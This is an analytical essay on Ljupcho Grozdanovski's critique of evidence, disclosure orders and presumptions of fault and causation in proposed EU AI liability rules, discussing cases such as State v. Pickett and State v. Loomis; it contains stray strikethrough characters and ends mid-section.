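# Ljupcho Grozdanovski on burden of proof and evidence in EU AI liability law

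## The problem of proving AI harm and Grozdanovski's approach to it

Ljupcho Grozdanovski is a legal scholar at the Belgian research foundation FNRS and the University of Liège. He works on the theory of legal evidence, which covers what counts as proof in court, who has to supply it, and what happens when nobody can. In recent years he has applied that theory to artificial intelligence. He mainly criticizes two liability laws that the European Commission proposed in September 2022, partly to help people claim compensation when an AI system harms them. He thinks they help less than they seem to. He argues that they let the parties to a lawsuit show whether somebody followed the technical rules, but not why the system did what it did.

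### What a claimant has to prove

Someone who wants compensation from a person with whom she has no contract must ordinarily prove damage, fault and a causal link between the two. Damage can be lost money or an injury, for example. Fault means that the defendant did something wrongful or wrongfully failed to act. Lawyers commonly check for a causal link with the "but-for" test, which asks whether the damage would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The claimant normally bears the burden of proof for all three, which means that she loses if any of them stays unproved. She therefore gets no compensation if she cannot prove the causal link, however serious the damage and the fault.

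When an AI system causes harm, the damage is usually easy to prove, but the other elements of a claim are harder. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) attributes this difficulty to AI's complexity, autonomy and opacity (the "black box" effect). Victims may struggle to identify whom to sue or be unable to afford to gather the evidence. They face high up-front costs and longer proceedings, and some will decide not to sue.

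Identifying the right defendant can be hard even before anyone examines how the AI system works. Botero Arcila (2023), in *AI Liability in Europe*, imagines harm from a system whose output a human resources professional was supervising. It may be unclear whether the developer, the company that bought the software, or the supervisor should be liable, and each can blame the others.

Causation is even harder to prove. Grozdanovski's *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* (2024) gives the example of a loan applicant refused by a racially biased system that screens applications for a bank. She would struggle even to suspect the bias, because she cannot see whom else the system approved and does not know how the bank normally assesses credit. To win, she would have to show that the output was biased, for instance because the system linked place of residence to ability to repay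 and that link weighed heavily in her refusal. She would then have to show where the bias came from. It may have been in the data that the developers used, or the system may have picked it up through its own learning. The source of the bias could change who ought to pay, and she cannot identify it alone.

### Three EU instruments

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI before harm occurs. It bans a few uses of AI and sets strict conditions for allowing high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring or border control. Providers must check their training data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. Grozdanovski finds almost nothing in the Act about what happens to people whom a system still harms.

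The AI Liability Directive was the European Commission's proposal to fill that gap. It would have kept national fault-based claims, against any person and for any type of damage, but changed how claimants prove them. A court could have made a disclosure order, which forces a party to hand over evidence it holds. It could also have applied a rebuttable presumption, treating a fact as established once the claimant had shown certain other facts, unless the defendant disproved it. The Commission did not propose reversing the burden of proof because it feared that heavier liability risks would hamper innovation. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

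The 1985 Product Liability Directive makes producers liable for damage caused by defective products, meaning products that fail to provide the safety people have a right to expect. The claimant does not have to prove that anyone was at fault, but she must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The Council of the EU adopted a revised version on 10 October 2024, according to Mondaq's *Nouvelle Directive Produits*, and that version expressly covers software.

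The Commission designed the AI Act and the two liability directives to fit together. A provider's failure to meet its duties under the AI Act was to be an important trigger for the rules in the AI Liability Directive that made proof easier. Much of Grozdanovski's criticism concerns this link. He worked from the 2022 drafts of both directives and a leaked text of the AI Act from January 2024, so some of his details no longer match the final laws.

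### From presumptions to algorithms

Grozdanovski came to AI from procedural law. His doctoral thesis at Aix-Marseille examined how parties put forward presumptions in EU law, how courts assess them and how opponents rebut them. The Jean Monnet Program's *Ljupcho Grozdanovski*, a profile from his time as a postdoctoral researcher, dates the thesis to 2015. A book, *La présomption en droit de l'Union européenne*, followed in 2019. This earlier work distinguishes presumptions that hold without any prior evidence, such as the presumption of innocence, from those that a party can rely on only after proving something else. The distinction matters for AI because, as he points out, the presumptions in the revised Product Liability Directive require claimants to provide such proof first.

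Grozdanovski's first major article on algorithms, *In Search for Effectiveness and Fairness in Proving Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021), dealt with hiring. It argued that discrimination by an algorithm seems impossible to prove and so escapes EU non-discrimination law. *Teaching fairness to artificial intelligence*, published in the same journal three years earlier, had already warned that victims could not prove their case without access. Grozdanovski added that employers face a difficulty too, because they have to justify a difference in treatment as legitimate, proportionate and necessary, and can hardly do that without knowing why the software treated people differently.

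*In Search of Effectiveness and Fairness in Proving Algorithmic Discrimination* (Vida, 2021) summarises a seminar at which Grozdanovski weighed three responses. Courts could presume discrimination whenever an algorithm does the recruiting, which he rejected as too harsh on businesses. They could leave the law as it was, which he admitted most courts and scholars preferred. He chose the third option, which was to reinterpret the existing law. For claimants, he read the non-discrimination directives together with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means. Recruiters would then have to explain beforehand how the algorithm works and afterwards why it reached a particular decision. For employers, he proposed a new defence under which liability could pass to the producer if the employer proved that the system had developed the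 bias autonomously.

Both halves of Grozdanovski's approach have weaknesses. Article 22 does not set out the content or scope of any explanation, as he later acknowledged, so he infers a lot from it. The defence seems weaker still. An employer would have to look inside the same black box to prove that the bias arose on its own, and a rejected candidate who had proved discrimination might find that she had sued the wrong company. Grozdanovski told the seminar that the consequences of shifting liability to producers would become clear only once courts had applied the idea.

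In a 2022 article on "algorithmic agency" for the French journal *Réseaux*, Grozdanovski suggested that when nobody proves that a human caused the harm, the person who accepted the risk of it should compensate the victim. That could be a programmer who released a system with a record of certain malfunctions, or a user who knew what harm such systems typically do and used one anyway. He did not propose treating software as a person. On his account, AI systems can imitate human skills but lack empathy and the ability to tell right from wrong. The rule has some appeal, but it doesn't settle what happens when programmer and user both accepted the risk, and it also requires the claimant to prove what the defendant knew.

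Grozdanovski's 2024 article is about the evidence a court needs before it can decide who should pay for harm caused by AI. It does not address who that should be. He has continued to work on the subject since. The publications of JUST-AI, the research centre he coordinates in Liège, include a 2025 chapter whose title calls the two directives BRIEF, short for "Barely Reinforcing and Integrating Effective Fairness".

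### What litigants need to be able to do

Grozdanovski holds rules of evidence to two standards, accuracy and fairness. A court should find out what really happened, because a decision based on wrong facts is unlikely to be just. Each side should also have the same chance to obtain evidence, present it and answer the opponent's. EU law protects this equal chance through the right to a fair trial in Article 47 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, and in particular through equality of arms, the principle that neither party may be put at a substantial disadvantage in presenting its case.

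Grozdanovski begins by asking what the parties to a dispute would have to understand, and be able to explain to a judge, to take a meaningful part in deciding it. A lawyer would normally begin with the statute and ask what it requires the parties to prove. No court had yet applied the new EU rules, so he looked for his answer mainly in American and Canadian cases, and then assessed the two directives against it.

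Grozdanovski's standard is a list of what he calls procedural abilities, an idea that goes back to the capabilities approach in political philosophy. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed that approach, ask what people need to be able to do and be to live a meaningful life, rather than looking for universal principles of justice. Nussbaum proposed ten basic capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment. In 2018, the legal scholar Abenaa Owusu-Bempah drew up a comparable list of ten for the courtroom. A defendant should be able to understand the charge, the evidence, and the trial process with its possible consequences. She should also be able to follow the proceedings, instruct a lawyer, choose a plea, decide whether to give evidence, and give it. The last two items cover other decisions the trial may require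 and any further ability the court considers relevant.

The words "charge" and "plea" show that this list is meant for criminal trials. Grozdanovski applies it to compensation claims without much discussion, and several of his leading cases also come from criminal justice. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), an Indigenous prisoner challenged risk-assessment tools whose makers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. There is a strong case for insisting that people understand everything said against them when their liberty is at stake, but lawmakers have more room to accept a rule that is cheap to apply and roughly right when the dispute is over who bears a financial loss. Still, his argument relies mainly on the abilities to understand evidence and to give it, which matter in any trial, and Article 47 applies to civil claims too. He is also open about how much his own convictions drive him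 here, writing that in his personal view litigants should feel they have "a discursive space where they can speak their truth".

### The refuge of ignorance

The article's central image comes from Spinoza's *Ethics*, in which a stone falls from a roof and kills a man walking below. If you explain that the wind blew it down, some believers will ask why the wind blew at that moment and why the man was passing, and keep asking until you give up and say that God willed it. Spinoza called this answer, which ends the questions without explaining why the stone fell, "the refuge of ignorance".

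Grozdanovski thinks human agency now plays the role that God's will once did. When an AI system causes harm, lawmakers assume that a human, a programmer or a user, is the root cause. He argues that they assume this out of long habit, without conclusive evidence that it is always true. The habit did little damage in the past, because any proper inquiry would have traced the cause to a human anyway. The assumption becomes doubtful once a system can develop a bias that nobody put there. In his view, lawmakers could then have given litigants the means to investigate, but preferred to assume. He calls this attitude "discovery-phobic" and suspects that lawmakers want to avoid proof that a system caused harm by itself, because it would force lawyers to rethink agency throughout liability law.

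I̶t̶ is a good image, but it proves less than he wants.

A legislator who makes a developer pay need not claim anything about what caused the harm, unlike the believer in Spinoza's story, who makes a false claim about why the stone fell. Employers are liable for their employees' mistakes, and in many countries keepers of animals are liable for what the animals do, even though neither did the harm themselves. Such rules settle who should bear a loss, and they can be based on who profits from the activity or who is best placed to insure against it. Grozdanovski's own 2022 rule works the same way, since it picks a human to pay specifically when nobody has proved that a human caused the harm.

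His criticism is stronger against fault-based liability, where the claimant alleges that somebody's wrongful conduct caused the damage. A court that accepts this without asking how the system reached its output is partly guessing. Product liability falls somewhere in between, because it requires a causal link between a defect and the damage but no wrongdoer.

### Ad hoc and post hoc explanation

Grozdanovski separates two kinds of explanation to identify what evidence would get a court out of the refuge. An ad hoc explanation describes how people designed a system and whether it met the standards set in advance. ("Ad hoc" does not mean improvised here; computer scientists would more often say "ante hoc".) The AI Act's duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight all provide material for such explanations. A post hoc explanation describes, after the event, how the system reached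 a particular output.

An ad hoc explanation might show the loan applicant that the provider had examined its training data for bias and kept the required records. She would then know whether the provider obeyed the law, but not why the system refused her. Grozdanovski stresses that a bias can appear even in a system whose makers followed every standard. A post hoc explanation might show how heavily her place of residence counted in the refusal.

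How well anyone can produce such an account depends on the model. Grozdanovski describes a spectrum of models, drawing on a 2020 survey by the computer scientist Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. A person can follow a small decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of if-then tests, from start to finish. A deep neural network has too many layers of calculation for that, so engineers use indirect methods. They can score how much each input variable affected the output, build a simpler model that imitates the original, or explain only a small part of the system's behaviour.

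He concedes that none of these methods "magically delivers accurate explanations". The explanations may be unfaithful to the model they describe, or leave out too much detail to show how it made its prediction. This is a problem for his argument, because a judge who accepts a neat but unfaithful account has only replaced one convenient belief with another. He answers that post hoc explanations are still perhaps the most convincing evidence of causation available, and that a fair trial needs both kinds. In his example, litigants need to know why the Tesla in their case turned right instead of left, and they can't learn that from five years of statistics on Tesla's cars or from proof that the factory met its manufacturing standards.

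## Disclosure orders and the explanations they can give

To prove a claim about an AI system, a victim first needs others to disclose the evidence. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be documented and logged, but it gives an injured person no right to see the records. Article 3 of the AI Liability Directive, set out in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), would have let national courts order companies to produce them. The revised Product Liability Directive gives courts a similar power in claims about defective products.

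### How a victim would have obtained an order

People already suing for damages could have requested a disclosure order under Article 3, as could "potential claimants" who were still deciding whether to sue. The European Commission included potential claimants because so many people help to design and run a high-risk system that a victim may not know who is at fault. A court could have ordered disclosure from the system's provider, anyone who carries the provider's duties under the AI Act, or the system's user, typically the bank or employer that runs it.

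A potential claimant would first have had to ask the company for the evidence and be refused. The company would have faced no penalty for refusing at that point, whereas defying a court order would have led to a presumption that it had breached its duty of care. To obtain such an order, the claimant would have had to show the court enough facts and evidence to make her claim "plausible", a term the proposal does not define. Ziosi, Mökander and colleagues (2023), in *The EU AI Liability Directive (AILD)*, suggest that the vagueness may be deliberate, because it lets courts adapt. But they add that a layperson can hardly judge how much evidence is enough, and that a company that knows its own documentation is well placed to persuade her that her suspicion is implausible.

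Article 3(2) requires a claimant to make "all proportionate attempts" to get the evidence from the defendant. Grozdanovski treats this as a condition for every request, as do Ziosi and colleagues. According to the European Commission's explanatory memorandum, it applies only when the claimant wants evidence from a company she isn't suing. For example, if she sues a bank and a software developer holds the training data, she has to try the bank first. The recitals support this narrower reading, but the article's wording allows both.

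Disclosure orders under Article 3 covered only high-risk systems, because the AI Act requires detailed records for those systems alone and the European Commission did not want to impose the same paperwork on everyone else. Grozdanovski's main examples, recruitment and credit scoring, both count as high-risk. Article 3 does not extend disclosure to opaque systems outside that category. Ziosi and colleagues write that disclosure would cover them too, but the provision they cite concerns the presumption of causation.

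Courts could order only the disclosure that was necessary and proportionate to support the claim. The recitals give the example of the parts of a record or data set needed to prove a breach of the AI Act. Judges also had to weigh everyone's legitimate interests, especially trade secrets. A trade secret would not have blocked disclosure, because the court could restrict access to the documents and the hearing to a small number of people. Ziosi and colleagues still see room for abuse, because a company can make vague claims of confidentiality and a judge can hardly say how much evidence of discrimination is necessary before anyone has proved discrimination.

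### The rejected job applicant

Grozdanovski's first criticism is that this leaves national judges too much discretion. The proposal aimed at minimum harmonisation, setting common minimum requirements and leaving the rest to national law. He sees no guarantee that a French and a German court would order disclosure under the same conditions.

He illustrates the risk with a job applicant of colour who suspects that recruitment software rejected him because of his ethnicity. To argue this, the applicant needs to know how the algorithm works and who made the shortlist. The employer refuses to tell him, so he asks a court to order disclosure. One judge might rely on *Meister* (C-415/10), a 2012 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer chose or by what criteria. That judge could find that the employer has a legitimate interest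 in withholding the information and dismiss the request. Another judge might start from the AI Act, which lists recruitment as high-risk, and order disclosure to check whether the employer complied with it.

The clash is milder than he suggests. In *Meister* the Court held that the EU's non-discrimination directives gave the applicant no right to the information. It did not forbid judges from ordering disclosure under another law, and Article 3 would have been such a law. The ruling also helps the applicant, because a national court may count an employer's refusal to give any information among the facts that lead it to presume discrimination.

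Judges would still have differed, but I̶ minimum harmonisation is the wrong culprit.

That approach allowed countries to treat claimants better than the directive required, but not worse. The differences would have come from words like "plausible" and "proportionate", which two judges in the same city can apply differently. These differences would have remained even if the directive had banned all national variation, at least until the Court of Justice ruled on enough cases to narrow them.

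### Compliance records and the refused loan

Grozdanovski's more serious complaint is that the evidence a claimant obtains through a disclosure order can support only ad hoc explanations, which concern design and compliance.

In Grozdanovski's credit-scoring example, the system learns that the people the bank approved in the past mostly lived in white neighbourhoods, and it starts to favour those neighbourhoods. A refused applicant wants to know whether, but for the system's use of address, the bank would have approved the same people. The provider's files may be in perfect order without containing the answer, because nothing obliges the provider to record it. A gap in the files would not help her much either, because Grozdanovski attributes the discrimination to the link the system drew between address and repayment, which careless record-keeping did not create.

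### Four North American cases

He bases his view of what litigants need on court cases, and four of them carry most of the weight.

In *State v. Pickett*, New Jersey prosecutors charged Corey Pickett and an alleged accomplice with firing into a crowd, killing one person and injuring a ten-year-old girl, as the Associated Press (2021) reported. Some of the DNA from two guns and a ski mask was unsuitable for traditional analysis, so the prosecutors sent it to the company Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, uses statistics to estimate whether a given person contributed to a mixed sample, and it linked Pickett to one gun and the mask. His lawyers asked for the source code to have it checked independently. The company called the code a trade secret, and the trial judge denied the request.

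Grozdanovski says nobody could realistically examine TrueAllele's code, which had about 170,000 lines and by one estimate would take eight and a half years to read. The argument therefore shifted to the testimony of the company's own expert, validation studies, and other courts' statements about the program. He describes this as a move from proof to reputation, which courts are likely to make whenever direct proof is unavailable, though he leaves open whether European courts will do the same.

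The appellate court reversed that decision in February 2021, ruling that an independent expert could examine the code before the hearing on whether to admit the evidence, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021). The clinic had filed a brief arguing for that result. "Hiding the source code is not the answer," the judges wrote in the opinion published by New Jersey Courts. They told the company to produce the code under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. Criminal Legal News reports that they also called the earlier rulings in TrueAllele's favour a "house of cards", because one court after another had relied on the same remark without examining it. *Pickett* therefore supports opening up systems more strongly than Grozdanovski's account suggests. It also shows judges ordering disclosure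 with confidentiality protections, as Article 3(4) would have allowed European judges to do.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend by comparing them with a similar group. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of involvement in a drive-by shooting. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and the judge saw his COMPAS scores before sentencing him. Loomis argued that he could not verify the scores without knowing how the tool weighed its factors, and that its use of gender was improper. The Wisconsin Supreme Court (which Grozdanovski sometimes places in Minnesota) upheld the sentence. It cited studies from other states, including New York, that had found COMPAS generally accurate, although Loomis had cited a Californian study that found no sound evidence of its accuracy. The court held that judges could use the scores as an aid, but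 not to decide how severe a sentence should be. It also accepted that Loomis would have received "the exact same sentence" without them.

In *Ewert v. Canada*, the prisoner challenged five psychological and actuarial tests, complaining that the prison service had known for years that they might be unreliable for Indigenous people and had never checked. Grozdanovski reports that Ewert failed for lack of proof, because he could not show that the tests worked so differently for Indigenous prisoners that using them was arbitrary. That was his constitutional claim. The article leaves out that Ewert won on another point, when the Supreme Court of Canada declared that the prison service had breached its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information was accurate. The omission is odd, since a duty to check a tool before relying on it is close to what Grozdanovski wants.

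*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises* arose from MiDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraudulent claims. MiDAS flagged a claim, generated a questionnaire, applied a fixed logic tree and sent notices that alleged fraud without giving reasons. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment, and people had 30 days to appeal. One woman said she learned of the finding only months later, when she filed for bankruptcy. The plaintiffs argued that MiDAS had found fraud where there was none and that the agency should not have relied on it. A federal court held that their injury was "fairly traceable" to the companies behind the system. American courts use that test to decide whether someone may sue, so the ruling made nobody liable, though Grozdanovski reads it as a decision about who was responsible. He acknowledges that the court asked for no post hoc explanation of what MiDAS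 had done.

### What the cases can support

Grozdanovski finds the same two questions in these disputes: was the output accurate, and why did a human rely on it? The summary in JUST-AI's *Publication alert* recommends that, if nobody can prove an output was accurate, the companies that made and used the system should state why they thought it was. Grozdanovski calls the trend emerging rather than consolidated, which is fair for a handful of cases.

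Litigants' arguments are an imperfect guide to their needs, because people argue whatever the law makes relevant. New Jersey requires scientific evidence to come from a reliable method, Loomis invoked a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and Ewert invoked a statute that required it, so they all talked about accuracy. Grozdanovski emphasizes that only the EU legislature seems interested in whether companies met technical standards, but litigants in Wisconsin had no AI Act to invoke. A claimant whose case depends on a breach of the AI Act will rightly want compliance records.

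The software also differs from the black boxes that worry him. Programmers wrote TrueAllele line by line, MiDAS followed logic trees, and Ewert's tests were actuarial tools. They were hard to challenge because a company kept the workings secret or an authority had not checked them, and access or a validation study can solve those problems. With either, a loan applicant might still not learn why a neural network refused her, because little of what a network learned from its data can be seen in its source code.

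All four cases also arose from state action, and in three of them liberty was at stake. The judge in *Pickett* stressed that code review is critical "especially where civil liberties are on the line", as quoted in Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. Two fairly modest points carry over to civil claims. A party often cannot test a machine's output without access to the machine, and a court can grant access without giving away trade secrets. The claim that every claimant needs a post hoc explanation goes much further, and *Loomis* and *Cahoo* do not support it, since both courts reached their decisions without one.

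The proposal itself also limits his question about human reliance, because the European Commission left out cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a human then made the harmful decision. It reasoned that a victim can trace such harm to the human as easily as if no AI had been involved. A recruiter who reads a ranking and then picks a candidate would probably fall outside the directive. This gap is arguably worse than the one Grozdanovski concentrates on. If the recruiter always follows the ranking, her decision depends on how the software ranked the candidates, and tracing the decision to her does not explain it.

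### What "relevant evidence" could include

Grozdanovski says that disclosure would yield no meaningful information about how a system reached a harmful decision. But Article 3 covers "relevant evidence" about a specific high-risk system, and the recitals mention compliance with the AI Act only as an example. Logs record what a system did while it was running, so they provide the start of a post hoc explanation. Training data could show that the bank's past approvals clustered in white neighbourhoods. A court could arguably order access to the model itself.

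His argument from purpose is better. A judge can order only the disclosure that the claim requires, and if the claim is that the provider broke the AI Act, the judge may think compliance papers are enough. But the European Commission expected people to use the directive for discrimination claims too, where national law allowed them. If the applicant claims that the bank discriminated against her, the weight the system gave to her address is plainly relevant.

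The main limit is that the company receiving the order has to disclose only evidence "at its disposal". If the bank never analysed why the system refused her, it has no analysis to hand over, and Article 3 does not expressly require it to produce one. She could ask for the model, the data and the logs and hire an expert to analyse them, but she would then bear the cost. Ziosi and colleagues similarly argue that disclosure in general shifts the claimant's difficulty from obtaining the evidence to understanding it.

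Other EU rules do require companies to write explanations. In a footnote, Grozdanovski mentions a right under the AI Act to ask the user of certain high-risk systems for the main elements of a decision and the system's role in it. The final Act keeps this right in Article 86. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice held that people subject to automated credit assessments can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a bare formula is not enough. An applicant could use these rights first and take the answer to court. The lack of such a duty in Article 3 is therefore less damaging, though she would still have to find out whether the answer was true.

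One method that Grozdanovski describes, for models built from many decision trees, randomly shuffles the values of one variable and measures how much accuracy the model loses. A large loss suggests that the variable mattered. But if the model also uses income and rent, which vary with neighbourhood, shuffling the addresses may reduce accuracy only slightly, because the other variables carry much of the same information. The address will then look unimportant even if neighbourhood shaped many of the refusals. The score also describes the model's performance across all applicants, while a refused applicant wants to know about her own case.

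A more direct test is to run her application through the same model again with a different address. If the answer changes, the address made a difference, and this can be shown without relying on a simplified copy of the model. If it doesn't change, income or rent may still be a proxy for ethnicity. The test requires the version of the model that refused her, but Article 3(3) would have let courts order companies to preserve evidence only at the request of someone already suing. The bank could therefore have replaced the model while a potential claimant was still deciding whether to sue.

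Ziosi and colleagues would rather avoid the problem at the design stage. They cite research that favours models people can interpret directly over black boxes in high-stakes settings such as medicine, and they want the EU to reward providers who use interpretable models, for example with a simpler way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Where such a model performs well enough, using it seems better than ordering someone to explain an opaque one afterwards.

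### Harm that nobody notices

Article 3 and Grozdanovski's proposed improvements both depend on the victim suspecting that something is wrong. Ziosi and colleagues think this is where the directive first fails. A refused loan at least gives the applicant a reason to ask questions, although she may not know that the bank used an algorithm. But if a website never shows a woman the adverts for better-paid jobs, she has no refusal to question. She cannot present plausible facts about a harm she has not noticed, and even a perfect post hoc explanation would not help her because she would never ask for it. Ziosi and colleagues recommend giving providers incentives to share information about high-risk systems with trusted outsiders, such as independent auditors, who could then warn the groups most likely to face biased results.

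## Presumptions of fault and causation

To keep companies from ignoring disclosure orders, the AI Liability Directive would have had courts presume that a defendant who disobeyed one had breached its duty of care. A court could then have presumed that this breach led to what the AI system did. Grozdanovski objects to both presumptions. Some of his objections hold up, but he also misreads important parts of the proposal.

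### When a defendant disobeys the court

Under Article 3(5), if a defendant in a lawsuit fails to disclose or preserve evidence as the court ordered, the court must presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. For example, if the claimant wanted training records to show that the data were poor, the court presumes a breach of the data-quality rules, but not of any cybersecurity rules. The defendant can rebut the presumption with contrary evidence.

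The European Commission chose this sanction because other ways of enforcing an order could delay the case and add to the claimant's costs. It works only against defendants, so a software company that holds the evidence but has not been sued risks no presumption. Li and Schütte, in *The Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*, see little in the proposal that would make such a company cooperate.

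### From fault to output

A claimant has to connect the defendant's fault to the AI system's output, and the output to her damage. The presumption in Article 4 covers only the connection between fault and output, which is usually the harder one to prove.

Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, gives an example of the difficulty. A bank's face-recognition software wrongly identifies a customer, Ms Smith, as a robber. The bank freezes her accounts, so she misses payments and loses her home. Only a quarter of the images used to train the software showed women. Even if Ms Smith proves that this breached the AI Act, the developer can reply that software trained on balanced images might also have misidentified her, since even very good systems make mistakes. To rebut this, she would have to show how that hypothetical software would have classified her face.

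Article 4(1) would have spared her this if three conditions held:

- The defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent the damage that occurred. The claimant could prove this, or the court could presume it under Article 3(5).
- It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output.
- The claimant had proved that the output caused the damage.

The recitals illustrate the limits of the presumption of causation with a provider who fails to file a document with the authorities. The provider has broken a rule, but the rule does not exist to prevent physical injury, and the missing document did not change what the system did. By contrast, if a rule confines a system to a certain area and the system causes damage outside it, the breach is reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output.

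The conditions for the presumption depended on whom the claimant sued and whether the system was high-risk. A provider of a high-risk system had to have broken one of the listed AI Act requirements, which concern training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and prompt correction of problems. For a professional user of such a system, such as a bank, it was enough that it had ignored the instructions, failed to monitor or suspend the system, or fed it irrelevant data. With any high-risk system, the defendant could avoid the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. With other systems, the presumption applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove.

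The presumption would have applied to a private user only if she had materially interfered with how the AI system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when she was required and able to. Hacker's example is an owner who puts an AI lawnmower on a gravel path, where it kicks up a pebble that hits a pedestrian.

### The asylum seekers

Grozdanovski tests the two presumptions on a hypothetical case. A member state uses a biometric identification system to assess asylum applications. Applicants from one country notice that they are always rejected, suspect a bias against their nationality and sue for discrimination. They ask the authority for information about the system's accuracy, and it refuses.

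The applicants first have to show that the directive covers their case. It applies to civil claims and, according to the European Commission, possibly to claims against the state. It does not cover harm from a human decision that the system merely informed, so the authority might argue that an official made the final decision. Kullas and Harta (2024), in *AI Liability*, doubt that this argument would always work. They point to a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision in itself because it played a key role in the bank's decision. An official who always follows the system seems to be in a similar position to the bank. The ruling interprets data protection law, though, and courts might not have extended it to liability.

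The authority's refusal does not create a presumption by itself. The applicants need a court order, and the court has to consider any threat to national security before making one. If the authority disobeys the order, the court presumes a breach, but this may not help Grozdanovski's applicants, because they ask about accuracy, which is the provider's responsibility under the AI Act. An authority that bought the system is a user, whose listed duties concern instructions, monitoring and input data. The applicants would do better to ask for the monitoring records, or to rely on a duty that binds the authority itself, such as a national rule against discrimination.

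Even if the court presumes that the authority failed to monitor the system, it must still be reasonably likely that this failure influenced the refusals. Hacker considers this requirement a problem for claimants, because human supervision usually comes after the output. If a bank employee had checked the match that implicated Ms Smith, the check could have stopped the bank from acting on the match but could not have prevented the software from producing it. The bank could therefore easily rebut the presumption of causation. The asylum seekers are better placed because they complain of a pattern of refusals. Proper monitoring might have revealed the early refusals and led the authority to suspend the system before it reached the later applicants.

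The applicants must also prove, without help from any presumption, that the system's output caused them damage that national law compensates. If they do, the court presumes that the poor monitoring led to the refusals, and the authority has to disprove it.

### Silence as a sign of fault

Grozdanovski thinks Article 3(5) infers fault too quickly from a refusal to hand over documents. He compares it to presuming that someone who skips lunch has an eating disorder, which may be true but needs more evidence. His objection is based on his theory that a presumption is indirect evidence, which should rest on proven facts that make the conclusion probable. A refusal is weak evidence of fault, since a company may simply fear for its trade secrets.

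But his comparison leaves out the judge. By the time Article 3(5) applies, a court has found the evidence necessary and proportionate, taken trade secrets into account and given the defendant a way to challenge the order. A company that still withholds documents it has gives more grounds for suspicion than a person who skips lunch. The presumption is also partly a sanction. Hacker defends it as an incentive to obey the order instead of delaying, and that reason holds even where withholding evidence proves little. Kullas and Harta would let member states choose the sanction, as EU directives on competition damages and representative actions do. They object that the EU would interfere too much with national procedure, so their objection gives Grozdanovski little support.

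A bigger problem is that the presumption might rarely arise. It covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a company that never kept the records required by the AI Act could truthfully say it has nothing to disclose. Hacker would close this gap by extending disclosure to evidence that a company is legally required to have, even if it must create the documents afterwards. He also discusses the similar rule for defective products, where he expects most defendants to disclose something and warns that they may overwhelm the claimant with inconclusive data. The presumption would then not arise, and the claimant would still lack a usable answer.

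### "First presumed then proven"

Grozdanovski's main complaint about Article 4 is that fault is "first presumed then proven". The court presumes fault because the defendant withheld evidence. But he says the claimant must still prove that same fault, without the withheld evidence, before the court will presume causation. He therefore questions the purpose of the first presumption.

Article 4(1)(a) accepts either fault that the claimant has proved or fault that a court "has presumed pursuant to Article 3(5)", so the asylum seekers would not have had to prove the breach again. Grozdanovski's paraphrase of the provision leaves out the court's presumption.

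His point is stronger for providers of high-risk systems. Under Article 4(2), the fault condition is met "only where the complainant has demonstrated" a breach of the listed requirements, which, read literally, excludes presumed fault. But Article 3(5) expressly requires courts to presume the breaches listed in Article 4(2), and it would be odd for a court to presume a breach and then ignore it. The more sensible reading is that Article 4(2) limits which breaches count, without changing how a court may establish them. Still, a provider's lawyer would argue for the literal reading, and the drafters could have settled the matter with a few more words. The rule for users has no "only", so Grozdanovski's example of an authority that bought its system is an awkward one.

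Li and Schütte identify a more serious version of the problem. Presumed breach of a duty counts as fault for the purpose of presuming causation. But fault is also a separate element of liability, and national law decides what a claimant must prove to establish it. In some countries the breach may be enough, while in others she may also have to show that the defendant was personally to blame. She could therefore benefit from both presumptions and still lose because she had not proved fault. This problem differs from the contradiction that Grozdanovski describes, but it could leave a claimant in much the same position.

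### Fault beyond the AI Act

Grozdanovski also argues that the proposal reduces fault to breaking technical rules, above all those of the AI Act. He thinks the proposal rests on a belief that lawful conduct cannot cause harm.

Grozdanovski is largely right about the presumption of causation for providers of high-risk systems, since under recital 26 only breaches of the AI Act count as their fault. But the listed requirements include a level of accuracy appropriate to the system's purpose, and accuracy is one of the things he says litigants care about. If the asylum seekers sued the provider, its compliance with the AI Act would depend partly on how accurate the system was.

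Grozdanovski overstates the restriction for other defendants. The recitals leave the definition of fault to national law, and every member state requires people to act reasonably in some form. A user might have a duty to choose a particular AI system for a certain task, or to keep some groups of people from being exposed to it. A national court could hold that the authority should not have used the system on people of a nationality nobody had tested it on, even if the authority followed the instructions perfectly. Hacker adds that such duties can come from case law as well as statute. Member states could also have kept national laws that reverse the burden of proof.

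An AI system can develop a bias without anyone having breached a duty, and under fault-based liability the claimant then gets nothing. A post hoc explanation would not help her, because it might show that nobody was at fault.

### "Excessive difficulty"

Under Article 4, claimants over high-risk systems would have received the presumption once they met the ordinary conditions, unless the defendant showed that they didn't need it. Claimants over other systems would also have had to persuade the court that the causal link was excessively difficult to prove, which the European Commission's memorandum calls a "condition for the applicability" of the presumption. Grozdanovski mistakes this extra requirement for a concession, and writes "Pity" because Article 4 doesn't mention excessive difficulty for high-risk systems too.

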